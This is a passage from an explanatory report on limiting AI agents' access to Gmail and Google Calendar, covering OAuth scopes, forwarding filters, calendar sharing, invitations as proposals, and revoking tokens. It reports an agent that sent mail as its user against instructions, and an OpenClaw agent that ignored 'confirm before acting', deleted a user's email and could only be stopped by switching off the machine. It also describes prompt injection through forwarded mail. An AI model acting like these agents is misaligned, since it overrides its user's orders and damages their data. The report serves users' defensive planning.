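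If the agent passes the job to another agent, the server can put the old "act" claim inside a new one, so that the token records the whole chain. But the service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, so a calendar service may not refuse a request because an agent earlier in the chain looks suspicious. Otsuka and colleagues say that each step should also narrow the permitted actions.

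This token identifies the agent better than a separate account does, because it also identifies the person the agent is working for. But it limits access less well. Its subject is Maya, so it normally carries her rights, and "calendar.read" again covers every calendar she can open. A service could check the "act" claim and give the agent less access than Maya has, but Jones and colleagues don't define any such limits. A token for the agent's own account gives access only to what Maya has shared, but it doesn't identify her.

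Token exchange became a standard in 2020, but support for the "act" claim is uneven. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April draft, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards define no consistent way to represent the actor across kinds of token, to specify what kind of entity it is, or to signal that a service supports the claim. The actor in Jones and colleagues' example is a human-sounding "admin", and the format gives a service no way to tell if an AI agent has taken that role.

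Microsoft's instructions for sending mail don't use the "act" claim. The service fills in the "Sender" field itself, based on the mailbox permissions of whoever is signed in. Logs can have similar gaps. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently recording who delegated what, or what the user wanted. A separate account at least puts the agent's name in the log, though an investigator would still have to find out why it acted.

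### What the recipient can tell

Even a perfect token wouldn't help the school, because tokens pass between software and services and never reach the person who reads the email. Suppose the school gets a message from mayas-agent@example.com saying that Maya agrees to pay for a class trip. The address identifies the account that sent the message, but it doesn't prove that Maya agreed or even that the account is connected to her, since anyone could have registered an address like that. A careful school secretary would phone Maya to check, so Maya would still have to deal with the request herself.

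The recipient may not realise that an agent wrote the message. Nylas, which sells mailboxes for agents, tells customers that recipients see a normal message with no "sent via" branding. A company that wants replies to its sales emails may like this, but it is then less open about using an agent, and that openness is what makes delegation different from impersonation. The agent can also blur the difference itself, as Polly did when it wrote as Vo from its own address.

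*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), an experimental draft published in June by two Google employees, proposes labels for such messages. An "Agent-of" field would show that a computer agent had sent the email and list the addresses of the people responsible for the agent. A second field, "Agent-attribution", would give further details for software to read. From "Agent-of", the school would know to contact Maya, but not what she had authorised the agent to do. The agent could have agreed to a trip she had never heard of. Signed delegation credentials, a separate line of work, are an attempt to supply that information.

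### What a second account costs

A user who gives an agent its own account still has to set up OAuth. In *How to Connect Your AI Agent to Gmail, Calendar and Drive*, Poncardas describes giving OpenClaw its own Google account and calls the process a "messy auth path." Poncardas had to create a project with Google, turn on each service, configure a consent screen and download a credentials file. Because the agent ran on a rented server with no browser, signing in also required a tunnel between the server and a laptop. Test projects have a seven-day limit, so Poncardas advises readers to publish theirs, which doesn't require Google's full verification for personal use.

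Google may also ask for a phone number to open an account, which is awkward for a user whose number is already attached to several. Business suites generally charge for each user, so an agent can cost as much as another employee. An employer may have to provide an account for an agent to be a Gmail delegate. A work account can only appoint delegates from the same organisation, so Maya couldn't make her agent's free Gmail account a delegate of her work mailbox.

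The provider may also mistake the agent for a spammer. In *Connect Openclaw to Gmail*, Perera warns that Google may ban a new account if its owner immediately connects it to command-line tools, and recommends using an established Gmail account for this method. The same guide later tells readers not to connect their personal account, which for most people is the established one, and to open a separate account for the agent. Perera writes for AgentMail, which sells agent mailboxes as a solution to this problem, and gives no figures for how often bans happen.

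The risk does have some basis, because Google warns that Gmail may temporarily lock a work account when several people sign in to it from different places. An agent on a rented server and a user checking on it from home might look similar, although Google doesn't mention that case. Perera also lists Gmail's sending limits of 500 emails a day for free accounts and 2,000 for Workspace. Those limits could matter to a sales team, but an agent dealing with one school is unlikely to reach them.

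Finally, the user has another credential to protect. Nous Research recommends keeping the agent's app password in a password manager or in a file that only the user's computer account can read. Someone who stole the password would find little worth reading in Maya's second mailbox, but could write to the school from an address the school trusts.

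## Why do users forward selected email instead of connecting the mailbox?

Maya's second mailbox starts out empty, so she has to forward school mail there before the agent can help with it. It would be simpler to connect her own mailbox and let the agent read only what the school sends, but Gmail has no permission that limits access by sender. Gmail does have other ways to limit access, but users often miss them, usually because the product they are connecting doesn't request them.

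### What Gmail's scopes permit

Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail's programming interface. Ten cover the whole account, and the other four work only in add-ons, which are small programs that run beside the message a user has open.

| Scope | Reading | Sending | Other powers | Google's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail.google.com | Everything | Yes | Deletes mail permanently, bypassing the trash | Restricted |
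| gmail.modify | Everything | Yes | Almost everything else, but can't bypass the trash | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Everything | No | Views settings | Restricted |
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels, not the body | No | None | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Drafts | Yes | Manages drafts | Restricted |
| gmail.send | No | Yes | None | Sensitive |
| gmail.insert | No | No | Adds messages to the mailbox | Restricted |
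| gmail.labels | No | No | Sees and edits the labels themselves | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.settings.basic | No | No | Changes settings and filters | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.sharing | No | No | Changes who can manage the mail; administrators only | Restricted |
| Four add-on scopes | The open message or thread | One of them | Work only while the user has the add-on running | Non-sensitive or sensitive |

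The tiers determine how closely Google reviews an app before the public can use it. Reading mail is in a stricter tier than sending it, which may surprise users who worry most about an agent sending mail. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, an agent that connects through IMAP, the older protocol that ordinary mail programs use, needs the broadest scope.

Gmail has a "read but don't send" permission, gmail.readonly, though some people complain that it doesn't. Their mistake is understandable when a tool requests more access than they want to give. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a user had set up a Google project with read-only scopes. But n8n's built-in Gmail connection also requested gmail.modify and gmail.compose, and signing in produced an error unless the user accepted everything. Other members recommended building a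 custom connection that requested only read access. Vo had the same problem with her calendar, but complaining to Polly was enough to fix it.

Read-only access also doesn't stop an agent from leaking email through its other tools. An agent with gmail.readonly and a web browser can't email Maya's bank statements to a stranger, but it could paste them into a form on the stranger's website.

A second complaint, that Gmail won't let an agent write drafts without also letting it send them, is correct. Google describes gmail.compose as "Manage drafts and send emails", and Google's *Method: users.drafts.send* confirms that software with this scope can send an existing draft. Some guides get this wrong, including one from Verdent, a software company, which recommends gmail.compose for "draft creation without sending" a few lines after describing the same scope as "Create and send drafts". If Maya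 follows that advice, only the agent's own software or instructions will stop it from sending email she hasn't approved, though she may think that Gmail will.

### Why Gmail can't limit an agent to the school's mail

The third complaint, that users can't limit an agent to certain messages, is also correct, except for the add-on scopes. No Gmail scope accepts a label, sender, thread or date range as a parameter.

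Google has also added narrower Gmail scopes. Its *Gmail API release notes* list scopes for labels and for inserting messages in March 2015, and gmail.metadata in November 2016. These limit what software can do, or how much of each message it can see, but not which messages it can reach. With gmail.metadata, for example, an agent couldn't read the body of an email from Maya's doctor, but it could see the sender and subject line.

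Google's MCP server for Gmail, which opened as a preview in April 2026, can ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, but it still uses Gmail's existing scopes. Google tells developers to register gmail.readonly, gmail.compose and gmail.modify, plus gmail.settings.basic if the agent will create filters.

Gmail's programming interface is perfectly able to pick out messages. Google's *Searching for Messages* explains that software can search by sender, date or label, much as a person does in the Gmail search box. A request for recent school mail might contain this query:

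```
from:school.example after:2026/11/01
```

But the software making the request chooses the query. In Google's *Method: users.messages.list*, the query is an optional setting on each request, and the token places no limit on it. Software that has just searched for the school can use the same token to search for the bank. A developer could hard-code the school query in a conventional program, but an agent's model writes its own queries.

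The add-on scopes show that Google can attach a permission to particular messages. Google's *Scopes* describes one that gives an add-on temporary access to the message the user has open and the rest of its thread, but to nothing else in the mailbox. If Maya's agent were an add-on, she could open the school's message about the class trip and ask the agent to deal with it. That would suit some jobs, but she would have to open every message herself, and an agent is most useful for mail she hasn't got round to.

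### How a forwarding rule selects messages

Forwarding gets Maya the limit she wants from a part of Gmail that has nothing to do with OAuth. Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account* describes the steps:

1. Maya adds the agent's address in her forwarding settings, and Gmail sends a verification link to that address.
2. Someone opens the link from the agent's mailbox. Nylas shows developers how to have software do this, so it doesn't have to be a person.
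3. Maya types her criteria into Gmail's search form, such as mail from school.example, and checks the results.
4. She turns the search into a filter and selects the option to forward matching mail to the agent.

After that, the agent's mailbox receives

(messages that arrive after step 4) ∩ (messages that match the filter) − (spam)

Before Maya shares any messages, step 3 shows her which of her old ones the rule would have caught. If they include a letter from the school counsellor, she can narrow the rule. A consent screen is less useful because it can tell her that an app will "view your email messages" but doesn't show her which ones.

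The same settings page has an option to forward a copy of all incoming mail. Google tells users who want to forward only certain messages to turn this option off first, and a user who overlooks the instruction will send the agent everything. Gmail displays a notice about forwarding for the first week, which gives the user a chance to catch the mistake, but forwarding continues after the notice disappears.

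Maya can also forward messages by hand, as Vo did. This is slower, but she sees each message before the agent does. With an automatic rule, Nylas can alert the agent's software within a second or two after a message arrives, so the agent may act on it before Maya sees it.

Automatic and manual forwarding also produce different messages. According to Nylas, Gmail's automatic forwarding keeps the original sender in the "From" line, while manual forwarding puts the forwarder there and moves the original details into the body. If the agent replies in the usual way, its answer goes to the school when the message was forwarded automatically, but to Maya when she forwarded it by hand. This makes manual forwarding safer, apparently by accident, because a hasty reply reaches the one person who can correct it.

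Forwarding also has a drawback. An agent that follows Maya's orders by email receives a message from her that is mostly someone else's words. If the school's newsletter contains the sentence "Please confirm attendance by replying to this address", the agent has to work out that the request comes from the school and not from Maya.

### How many messages does each method expose?

Suppose Maya has 24,000 messages in her Gmail account and receives 40 more each day, not counting spam. The school sends her 45 messages in 30 days. If she forwards mail by hand, she picks six messages, including two that arrived before those 30 days. These numbers are invented, but the proportions should be familiar to anyone who never deletes email.

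| Arrangement | Older messages | New messages in 30 days | Total the agent can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access to the mailbox | 24,000 | 1,200 | 25,200 |
| Rule that forwards everything | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Filter for the school's address | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Forwarding by hand | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Connecting the mailbox exposes 560 times as many messages as the filter. Much of the difference is old mail, which forwarding leaves out. In the first month, even a rule that forwards everything exposes less than 5% of what read access does.

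That advantage shrinks with time. If the mailbox starts with *H* messages, receives *n* a day, and *r* of those match the filter, then after *t* days the agent can read

- *H* + *nt* messages with read access
- *rt* messages with the filter, if its mailbox keeps them all.

After a year, read access would cover 38,600 messages. The rule that forwards everything would have copied 14,600, or 38% as many, and the school filter about 550, or 1.4%. A broad filter gradually copies more of the mailbox that Maya didn't want to connect, while a narrow one still copies little of it.

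The filter will also make mistakes. Suppose the school sends 45 messages and Maya wants the agent to see 40 of them. The other five are three login codes for the parents' website, a fee statement and a note from the counsellor. She also wants to share ten messages about school matters that come from other addresses, because the swimming teacher uses a personal account and other parents organise the lifts. The filter therefore finds 40 of the 50 messages she wants to share, plus five that she doesn't.

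She could catch some of the missing ten by forwarding anything with "school" in the subject line. But that rule wouldn't depend on the sender, so a stranger could get mail to the agent by putting "school" in the subject.

Message counts are only a rough guide to risk. Most of the 25,200 messages are probably receipts and newsletters, and exposing a single login code could do more damage than exposing all of those.

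### What the agent can't do with forwarded copies

The most obvious drawback of forwarding is that an automatic rule copies only messages that arrive after Maya creates it, so the agent can't look up what the school charged for last year's trip. She can forward old messages by hand if she remembers that they exist and can find them, but remembering and finding them is the kind of work she wanted the agent to do.

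Forwarding copies only incoming mail, so the agent doesn't see Maya's replies. If she accepts an invitation from her phone, the agent may remind her to answer it, or answer it again. She can bcc the agent when she writes to the school, but she has to remember every time. Nylas notes that forwarding doesn't synchronise folders or labels either, so the agent can't see that she has filed a message under "Done".

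The agent's separate address also has a practical drawback. Nylas warns that a reply from it breaks the thread on the user's side. Maya's mailbox then has the school's question but not the agent's answer, unless the agent copies her in.

Spam filtering causes another gap, because Gmail doesn't forward messages it classifies as spam. If Gmail mistakes the school's trip reminder for spam, the agent never receives it, and neither Maya nor the agent has a reason to look for it. An agent with read access to the mailbox could search the spam folder.

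Automatic forwarding may not be available at work, because Google Workspace administrators can turn it off for the whole organisation. One likely reason is that an intruder could also set up a rule that quietly sends copies of someone's mail to an outside address. Google tells users who see a forwarding notice they don't recognise to change their password immediately.

In exchange, forwarding keeps the originals safe from the agent. An agent with gmail.modify can move real messages to the trash, but one that only receives forwarded copies can damage only those copies. After a runaway deletion like the one in Summer Yue's inbox, Maya could forward the messages again. She should keep Gmail's copy in her inbox, as Google recommends. If she chose Gmail's option to archive each message after forwarding it, she might never see a message the agent overlooked.

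Forwarded copies can stay in the agent's mailbox after the user stops needing them there. Nylas keeps this mail for 30 days on its free plan and advises developers who need it for longer to store it in their own systems. Turning off the forwarding filter stops new copies but doesn't delete the existing ones.

### Login codes and hostile messages

Some emails can be used to get into an account. A password reset link lets whoever has it choose a new password, and a login code gets them past a security check. If Maya's Gmail forwards everything, the agent's mailbox receives these emails for every service that uses her address. Someone who gained control of the agent could ask a shop to reset her password, use the link sent to the agent's mailbox, and take over her shop account. Maya never gave the agent access to the shop, and no list of scopes would have shown her this risk.

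Read access to Maya's main mailbox carries the same danger, but users who forward everything may assume they have avoided it. A filter that forwards only one sender's mail limits the danger to that sender's codes, such as the three for the parents' website. Maya could also exclude messages that contain "code" or "password", but she would be guessing at the school's wording, and a filter that works in December may fail when the school changes its website in March.

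Forwarding doesn't prevent prompt injection either, since a copy contains the same text as the original. Google advises users of its Gmail MCP server not to let an AI application process email from unverified sources. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a large part of most people's email comes from such sources.

A sender filter follows this advice better than most arrangements do. If a stranger writes to Maya's main address, the message doesn't match the filter, so Gmail won't forward it. Harmful content could still reach the agent in three ways. An attacker could break into the school's account, the school could forward or quote something harmful without noticing, or an attacker could write directly to the agent's address. Nylas suggests preventing the last of these with an allowlist, so that the agent's mailbox accepts mail only from senders the user expects. Maya's list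 would need the school's address for automatic forwarding and her own for messages she forwards by hand.

Forwarding by hand gives the user a chance to stop a suspicious message, but only if she can see what is wrong with it. She would miss white text on a white background, and it would still reach the model.

### How Google Drive lets users choose files

Google Drive already has something like the permission that Gmail lacks. Its drive.file scope gives an app access only to files that the app created or that the user opened with it. As Google describes the process for desktop and mobile apps, the user signs in, approves the scope, and selects files to share in a file browser called the Google Picker. Google then sends the app the files' identifiers and a code that the app exchanges for a token. The token works on those files but not on the rest of her Drive.

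Google pushes developers towards this scope. Its *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells them not to request broad Drive access if their app only needs to work with specific files. Google's user data policy also treats Drive and Gmail differently. A Drive scope counts as restricted if it lets an app read or manage files "without the user individually granting file-by-file access". The Gmail definition has no exception for access granted message by message, presumably because users have no way to grant it.

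A message picker in Gmail would replace almost all manual forwarding. Maya would select her six messages, including the two old ones, and the agent would read the originals, so it wouldn't need to keep copies in a second mailbox. Google could enforce the limit on every request. When she disconnected the app, it would lose access to all six messages, as happens with files in Drive.

A message picker would do much less to replace a filter, because Maya can't pick a message that the school hasn't sent yet. Files suit a picker because people tend to work on the same ones for weeks, whereas a large part of an email agent's job is to handle mail that has just arrived. The Google Picker can let users select whole folders, and the nearest equivalent in Gmail would be a label. If access to a label also covered messages added to it later, Maya could have a filter apply the label "School" and share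 only that label. Gmail already has filters and labels, but it has no scope that limits a token to the messages under a chosen label.

### How Exchange Online limits applications to certain mailboxes

Microsoft offers a different kind of selection in Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, by limiting applications that run with no user signed in. A permission such as Mail.Read normally lets these applications read mail across the whole organisation. Microsoft (2022) acknowledged that this "leads to over-privileged applications" when it introduced a narrower alternative, which it fully released in July 2023.

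According to Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, an administrator defines a group of mailboxes, chooses a role such as reading calendars, and assigns that role to the application for that group only. In one of Microsoft's examples, a room-booking system gets access to calendars in specific regions. A change can take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach the application, which is a long time if the administrator needs to stop an agent that has gone wrong.

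The feature is easy to misconfigure. With a signed-in user, each limit narrows an application's effective authority. Here, the permissions add up:

effective authority = (organisation-wide permissions) ∪ (permissions for chosen mailboxes)

If an administrator gives an agent Mail.Read for one mailbox but forgets that it already has Mail.Read for the whole organisation, the agent can still read every mailbox. Microsoft describes an odder case involving the older feature this one replaces. If the old policy limits an application to mailbox A and the new role covers every mailbox except A, the application can read all of them.

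This feature does little to limit access within one person's inbox. It selects whole mailboxes, so it could keep an agent that works for Maya's employer out of her colleagues' mail, but the agent would still have access to everything in hers. She would also need an administrator to set it up, and personal accounts have no equivalent. An administrator could create a separate mailbox for the agent, limit the application to that mailbox, and have Maya forward mail to it. That would enforce the limit better, but she would still be relying on her original workaround of forwarding email.

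Outlook's folder permissions for human assistants come closer to what Maya wants. With a work account, she could have a rule move the school's messages into their own folder and share only that folder with the agent's account. The agent would read the original messages, including new ones as they arrived, and Microsoft would block its access to anything else. But this would be an odd use of a work account, and the school writes to her Gmail address.

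## Why do users share a calendar or ask the agent to send an invitation?

Google Calendar lets Maya share one calendar with her agent's account and keep the rest private, a kind of limit that Gmail lacks. She uses the sharing settings, which exist mainly for giving other people access. If she connects her own account instead, the app will usually request access to every calendar she can open. Some users are more cautious and give the agent no way to change their calendars. Instead, the agent creates events on its own calendar and sends the user invitations.

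### What each sharing level allows

The owner of a calendar chooses a level for each person or group. Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* lists five.

| Level | Ordinary events | Private events | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only free/busy | Busy times | Busy times | None |
| See event details | Read | Busy times | Email alerts about changes |
| Make changes (see private events as free/busy) | Read and edit | Busy times | Sees who else has access |
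| Make changes and see event details | Read and edit | Read and edit | Sees who else has access |
| Make changes and manage sharing | Read and edit | Read and edit | Changes who else has access |

Google's *New calendar sharing permission level and changes to recurring event visibility* (2026) announced the third level in July as a feature for leaders with assistants, although personal accounts have it too. Until then, anyone who could edit a calendar could also read the details of its private events, which were hidden from people who could only view it. If Maya had changed her agent's access from viewing to editing in June, she would also have let it read every private event on that calendar, perhaps without realising.

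The same update stopped users from making a single event in a recurring series private. If one event was already private, Google made the whole series private. If Maya had once made one swimming lesson private, an agent with the new level couldn't move any of the lessons, and she may struggle to work out why.

A user's limit on an agent can also fail because, when two settings conflict, the broader one applies. If Maya makes a calendar public with full details, her agent can see those details even if she shares only busy times with it. The same could happen at work if the agent has a company account and the company lets all staff see each other's events. For agents outside the company, the administrator may set a stricter limit than the user would. Google, for example, lets organisations restrict outside sharing to busy times.

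### What the calendar scopes allow

An older version of Google's list of calendar scopes had six entries, and the current one has 20. These matter most for an agent:

| Scope | Which calendars | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| calendar | All the user can open | See, edit, share and permanently delete calendars |
| calendar.events | All the user can open | View and edit events |
| calendar.events.readonly | All the user can open | View events |
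| calendar.events.freebusy | All the user can open | See busy times |
| calendar.events.owned | Those the user owns | View, create, change and delete events |
| calendar.app.created | Secondary calendars the app makes | View, create, change and delete events |
| Two add-on scopes | The event the user has open | View it, or edit it |

Google Calendar's scopes limit access better than Gmail's. An app can request busy times without event titles, or write access only to calendars it created. But no scope lets a user grant access to only one existing calendar, such as the family calendar.

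Many apps don't request the narrower scopes. To check when people are free, Donut, an app that arranges meetings between colleagues, asks users for permission to "see and download any calendar" they can access. Donut acknowledges on its help page that this scope also allows functions it doesn't use. Cronofy, a scheduling service, has a narrower free/busy connection that requests only busy times, the list of calendars, and the user's email address and profile.

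Google's own instructions may be part of the reason. Google's *Create events* tells developers to use the broadest scope, although Google's *Events*, the reference page for the same operation, lists three narrower scopes that also work. Google also has developers register four scopes for its Calendar MCP server, including calendar.events, so an agent connected this way can edit every calendar its user can edit.

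### Five calendars and one agent

Suppose Maya's Google account can open five calendars. She owns her personal calendar, the family calendar and one for medical appointments. Her work calendar belongs to her work account, which shares the calendar's event details with her personal account. Her mother lets her edit a calendar of hospital visits. Maya wants the agent to see when she is busy at work, edit the family calendar and see nothing on the other three.

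| Calendar | What Maya wants | Her account, with calendar.events | Her account, with events.owned and events.freebusy | Agent's account, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Busy times | Reads details | Busy times | Busy times |
| Family | Edit | Edits | Edits | Edits |
| Personal | Nothing | Edits | Edits | Nothing |
| Medical | Nothing | Edits | Edits | Nothing |
| Her mother's | Nothing | Edits | Busy times | Nothing |

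The broad scope gives the agent the access Maya wants on one of the five calendars, the narrower pair of scopes on two, and sharing on all five. She shares the work calendar from her work account at the free/busy level, gives the agent's account editing rights on the family calendar, and does nothing with the other three. The agent's account starts with no access to the calendar that lists her mother's hospital visits, so they stay hidden even though Maya doesn't control that calendar's settings.

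If each of five calendars can have one of three access levels (nothing, busy times or editing), there are 3⁵ = 243 possible arrangements. Sharing can produce any of them if the owners agree, but scopes can produce only a few, because each scope covers either all of Maya's existing calendars or all the ones she owns.

The agent still needs a token for its own account, and the consent screen may show the same request to "view and edit events on all your calendars". This sounds just as alarming, but "your" now refers to the agent, which still can't add anything to Maya's work calendar.

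### How the two-calendar pattern works

Maya might not want the agent to edit even the family calendar. In the two-calendar pattern, the agent can read the user's calendar but write only to its own. ChatPRD's *How to Safely Delegate Calendar Scheduling to an AI Agent*, from Claire Vo's company, turns part of her January trial into instructions. For a parents' evening at the school, Maya would follow them roughly like this:

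1. She lets the agent read the calendar it needs, but not change it.
2. She forwards the school's email to the agent.
3. The agent extracts the title, date, time, time zone and place, creates the event on its own calendar, and adds Maya as a guest.
4. Maya compares the invitation with the school's email, then accepts or declines.
5. If something is wrong, she has the agent delete that event by its ID and send one corrected invitation.

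ChatPRD also suggests telling the agent "Do not write to my calendar or send as me." Read-only access prevents the agent from writing to the calendar, but whether it sends messages as the user depends on the model following the instruction, as Vo discovered.

The agent needs a real calendar account to send invitations. In *I Gave My AI Agent a Mailbox*, Agent Paaru distinguishes emailing someone a calendar file from creating an event with that person as a guest. The second is more reliable because the calendar service sends a normal invitation and tracks the reply. A Google service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person, is a poor substitute because those created since March 2020 can't invite guests without domain-wide delegation, the power to act as other people in an organisation.

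Agent Paaru's first events went into the wrong calendar. The fix was to remove only the matching copies, create the events again on the agent's calendar, and check both calendars. If the agent had been unable to write to the wrong calendar, the attempt would have failed with an error message and left nothing to clean up.

A developer can get part of the pattern without a second account by combining the scope for busy times with the scope for calendars the app creates. In *Scope issue Calendar API*, a thread on a Google developer forum, someone tried this and got an "insufficient permission" error when listing the user's calendars. The narrow scopes were also missing from Google's PHP library, though its Java library now includes them. Even when the combination works, the agent sees busy times on all five of Maya's calendars. It also acts through her account, so guests would probably see her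 as the organiser.

### Why an invitation works as a proposal

An invitation puts a copy of the event on the guest's calendar. Guests can change the colour and reminders on their own copy but, by default, not the event itself. Maya can accept the invitation, reject it or, as Google's *Respond to event invitations* explains, propose another time unless it is an all-day event. The agent can then read her answer from the event. Invitations already let people ask before taking up each other's time, so nobody had to design an approval system for agents.

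The pattern also limits what the agent can delete. An agent with editing rights on a shared calendar can delete events that Maya or her husband added, while an agent using its own calendar can delete only events it created. Outlook's Author level sets a similar limit for human assistants by letting a delegate change only items they created. None of Google's five sharing levels does this.

Finally, when the agent sends an invitation from its own calendar, guests can see that the agent is the organiser. This has become more important since Google's *Updates to meetings made by a delegate user* (2026), which changed the emails sent when one person manages another's calendar. The first invitation used to come from the calendar's owner, while later changes and cancellations came from the assistant. Since March, all of them have come from the owner, to avoid confusing guests who had never heard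 of the assistant. But if an agent with editing rights cancels Maya's lunch, her friend gets a cancellation from Maya.

Google does keep some record of the difference. Google's *Events* describes separate "creator" and "organizer" fields, so software can check who added an event, but guests are unlikely to look there. In July, Google also began showing an icon in guest lists for a person's assistant. Google's *View supporting calendar delegates in meeting guest list* (2026) explains that the icon depends on contact data, not on sharing permissions. An agent with full editing rights could therefore have no icon, while a human assistant with no access could have one.

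### Email drafts as proposals

Users can apply the same idea to email by having the agent draft messages that they send themselves. In Gmail, permission to save drafts includes permission to send them, so it is safer for the agent to email Maya its suggested reply, which she copies into a message of her own.

| | Agent edits Maya's calendar | Agent invites Maya | Maya sends the agent's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
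| Who makes the final decision | The agent | Maya | Maya |
| What the agent can delete | Any event it can edit | Events on its own calendar | Nothing in Maya's mailbox |
| Whose name others see | Maya's | The agent's | Maya's |

A draft hides the agent's part in the work, but this matters less when Maya has read the message and chosen to send it. She also has more reason to check an email carefully than a calendar event, because the agent can cancel a mistaken event but nobody can reliably take back an email sent to the school.

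### What busy times and titles can reveal

Each free/busy query reveals very little. Google's *Freebusy* shows that a query returns only the start and end times of each busy period. This also protects against prompt injection, because an agent that never receives invitation descriptions can't see instructions that a stranger hides in them.

Over several weeks, though, busy times can form a revealing pattern. An hour every Thursday afternoon might be therapy, and a half-hour every weekday morning for six weeks might be radiotherapy. An agent that has read about a diagnosis in a forwarded email could easily interpret the second pattern. Titles are worse, since the agent could infer from a single entry such as "Interview" that Maya is looking for another job.

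She could hide an appointment by setting it to "Free" so that it doesn't block time. But the agent would then treat her as available and might schedule something over it, because it can't avoid her appointments without information about when she is busy.

### When an invitation does more than propose

Maya's settings determine whether an invitation waits for her decision. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three options: add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after she responds by email. The second option blocks invitations from strangers but not from her agent, which becomes a known sender once she has interacted with it. Only the third keeps the agent's suggestions off her calendar until she answers. Even then, people who can view her calendar may be able to see pending invitations unless she turns that off.

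Software can also create an event with the guest's answer already set to "accepted". Google's *Class EventAttendee* warns that this answer may revert to unanswered for guests who chose the second or third option. It gives no such warning for people who accept invitations from everyone, so a careless agent could apparently invite Maya to a meeting and accept for her.

The agent could do this more directly if Maya connected her own account to let it read her calendar. Google's Calendar MCP server lets agents respond to invitations, and its scopes permit editing, so the agent could send Maya an invitation from its own account and accept it from hers. If she instead shared her calendar for viewing only, the agent couldn't accept the invitation for her.

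After a user accepts an invitation, the agent is still the organiser and can move or cancel the event. According to Google (2018), the event updates on the calendars of guests who use Google Calendar whether or not the organiser sends notifications. The agent could therefore move the parents' evening to Wednesday after Maya had agreed to Tuesday, without emailing her.

If the agent invites Maya and the swimming teacher together, the teacher may get an email before Maya has decided anything. Google always emails guests who don't use its calendar when an event is created, changed or deleted, so correcting a mistake can mean sending them another message. Software can ask Google not to send notifications, but according to its documentation, "some emails might still be sent". By default, guests can also see who else is invited and invite more people. The agent should invite only Maya at first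 and add the teacher after Maya accepts. But no scope or sharing level enforces that order, so Maya has to rely on the agent's instructions or on other software that checks its actions.

### Adding many events at once

Invitations are a poor way to enter a whole basketball season. Maya would have to answer dozens of them, and she might start accepting without looking. Google also adds the events to each guest's primary calendar, when they need to go on the shared family calendar.

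Editing rights avoid both problems but again allow the kind of mistake Vo ran into, when Polly entered a whole schedule on the wrong days. None of the five sharing levels limits how many events someone can add, or requires the owner to confirm them. Anyone with ordinary editing rights can also permanently delete events from the calendar's trash, so Maya can't count on finding a deleted event there.

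For bulk entries, the agent could instead create a separate basketball calendar in its own account and share it with the family for viewing. They would see the games alongside their other events, and if every date was wrong, they could hide the whole calendar. But deleting the agent's account would also delete the basketball calendar, because a secondary calendar now disappears when its owner's account does. Google applied this rule to personal accounts in April and to Workspace accounts in October (*An update on secondary calendar lifecycle changes and a new API*, 2026). Maya should therefore keep anything she can't replace on a calendar she owns.

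## How can a user take access back?

Suppose Maya's daughter changes school in March and Maya no longer needs the agent. Maya may want to keep it from reading anything new, stop any task it has started, cut off other agents it has brought in, and delete whatever it has copied. A button marked "Remove access" may do only some of these things.

| What Maya wants | Does revoking the agent's token do it? |
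|---|---|
| Stop new access | Yes, once every service has stopped accepting the token |
| Stop an action under way | Partly: later calls fail, but work that a service has already accepted can continue |
| End access passed to other agents | Only if their credentials depend on that token |
| Remove data already copied | No |

### What does revoking a token stop?

Under RFC 7009, OAuth's standard for revoking tokens, an application requests cancellation of a token by sending it to the server that issued it. If the application sends a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. If the application sends only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token active, and the software can then use that to get a new access token.

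Since the application makes the request, the standard works best when a user is uninstalling trustworthy software. Maya can't rely on a malfunctioning agent to give up its own credentials. If she had connected her own account, she could instead remove the agent from the list of connected apps in her Google settings.

How soon the agent loses access after that depends on how the calendar service checks tokens. Some services check every token with the server that issued it, so a revoked token fails on the next call. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, which is faster, but a revoked token keeps working until it expires. An hour-long token issued at 10:00 and revoked at 10:05 could therefore work until 11:00. In those 55 minutes, an agent deleting one email a second would delete 3,300. Google warns developers that a revocation may take some time to have its full effect.

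Even if a user revokes a token quickly, that stops only the actions that depend on it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) raises the concern that the agent may already have used the token to create another credential, or to schedule a job that won't check the token again when it runs.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting email from her real inbox without asking. She says in a February post, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready for real*, that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

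Reports disagree about how many emails she lost. TechRadar says hundreds, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says her entire inbox. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, she had to switch off the Mac to stop the agent. Her own post supports the main facts but neither amount.

Yue's original instruction and her later commands to stop were messages to the agent, so they could work only if the software passed them on and the model obeyed them, whereas switching off the computer required neither. She could also have tried to revoke the agent's access in her email settings, so that further deletions would fail, or cancel the key it used to reach its language model, so that it couldn't choose another step. She might have been able to do either from her phone, although few people would think of changing their settings while their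 email was being deleted.

Switching off the computer worked because the agent was running on it. A user whose agent runs on a company's servers has no machine to run to. An agent may also have passed work to other services, and Zhu and Wang explain how that work can survive every ordinary sign that the agent has stopped. Suppose Maya's agent reserves a place in a swimming class and leaves a message in a queue, telling a booking agent to confirm the place at nine the next morning. That evening she does three things:

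1. She cancels the task, and the software acknowledges the cancellation.
2. She revokes the agent's token.
3. She closes the agent and checks that it is no longer running.

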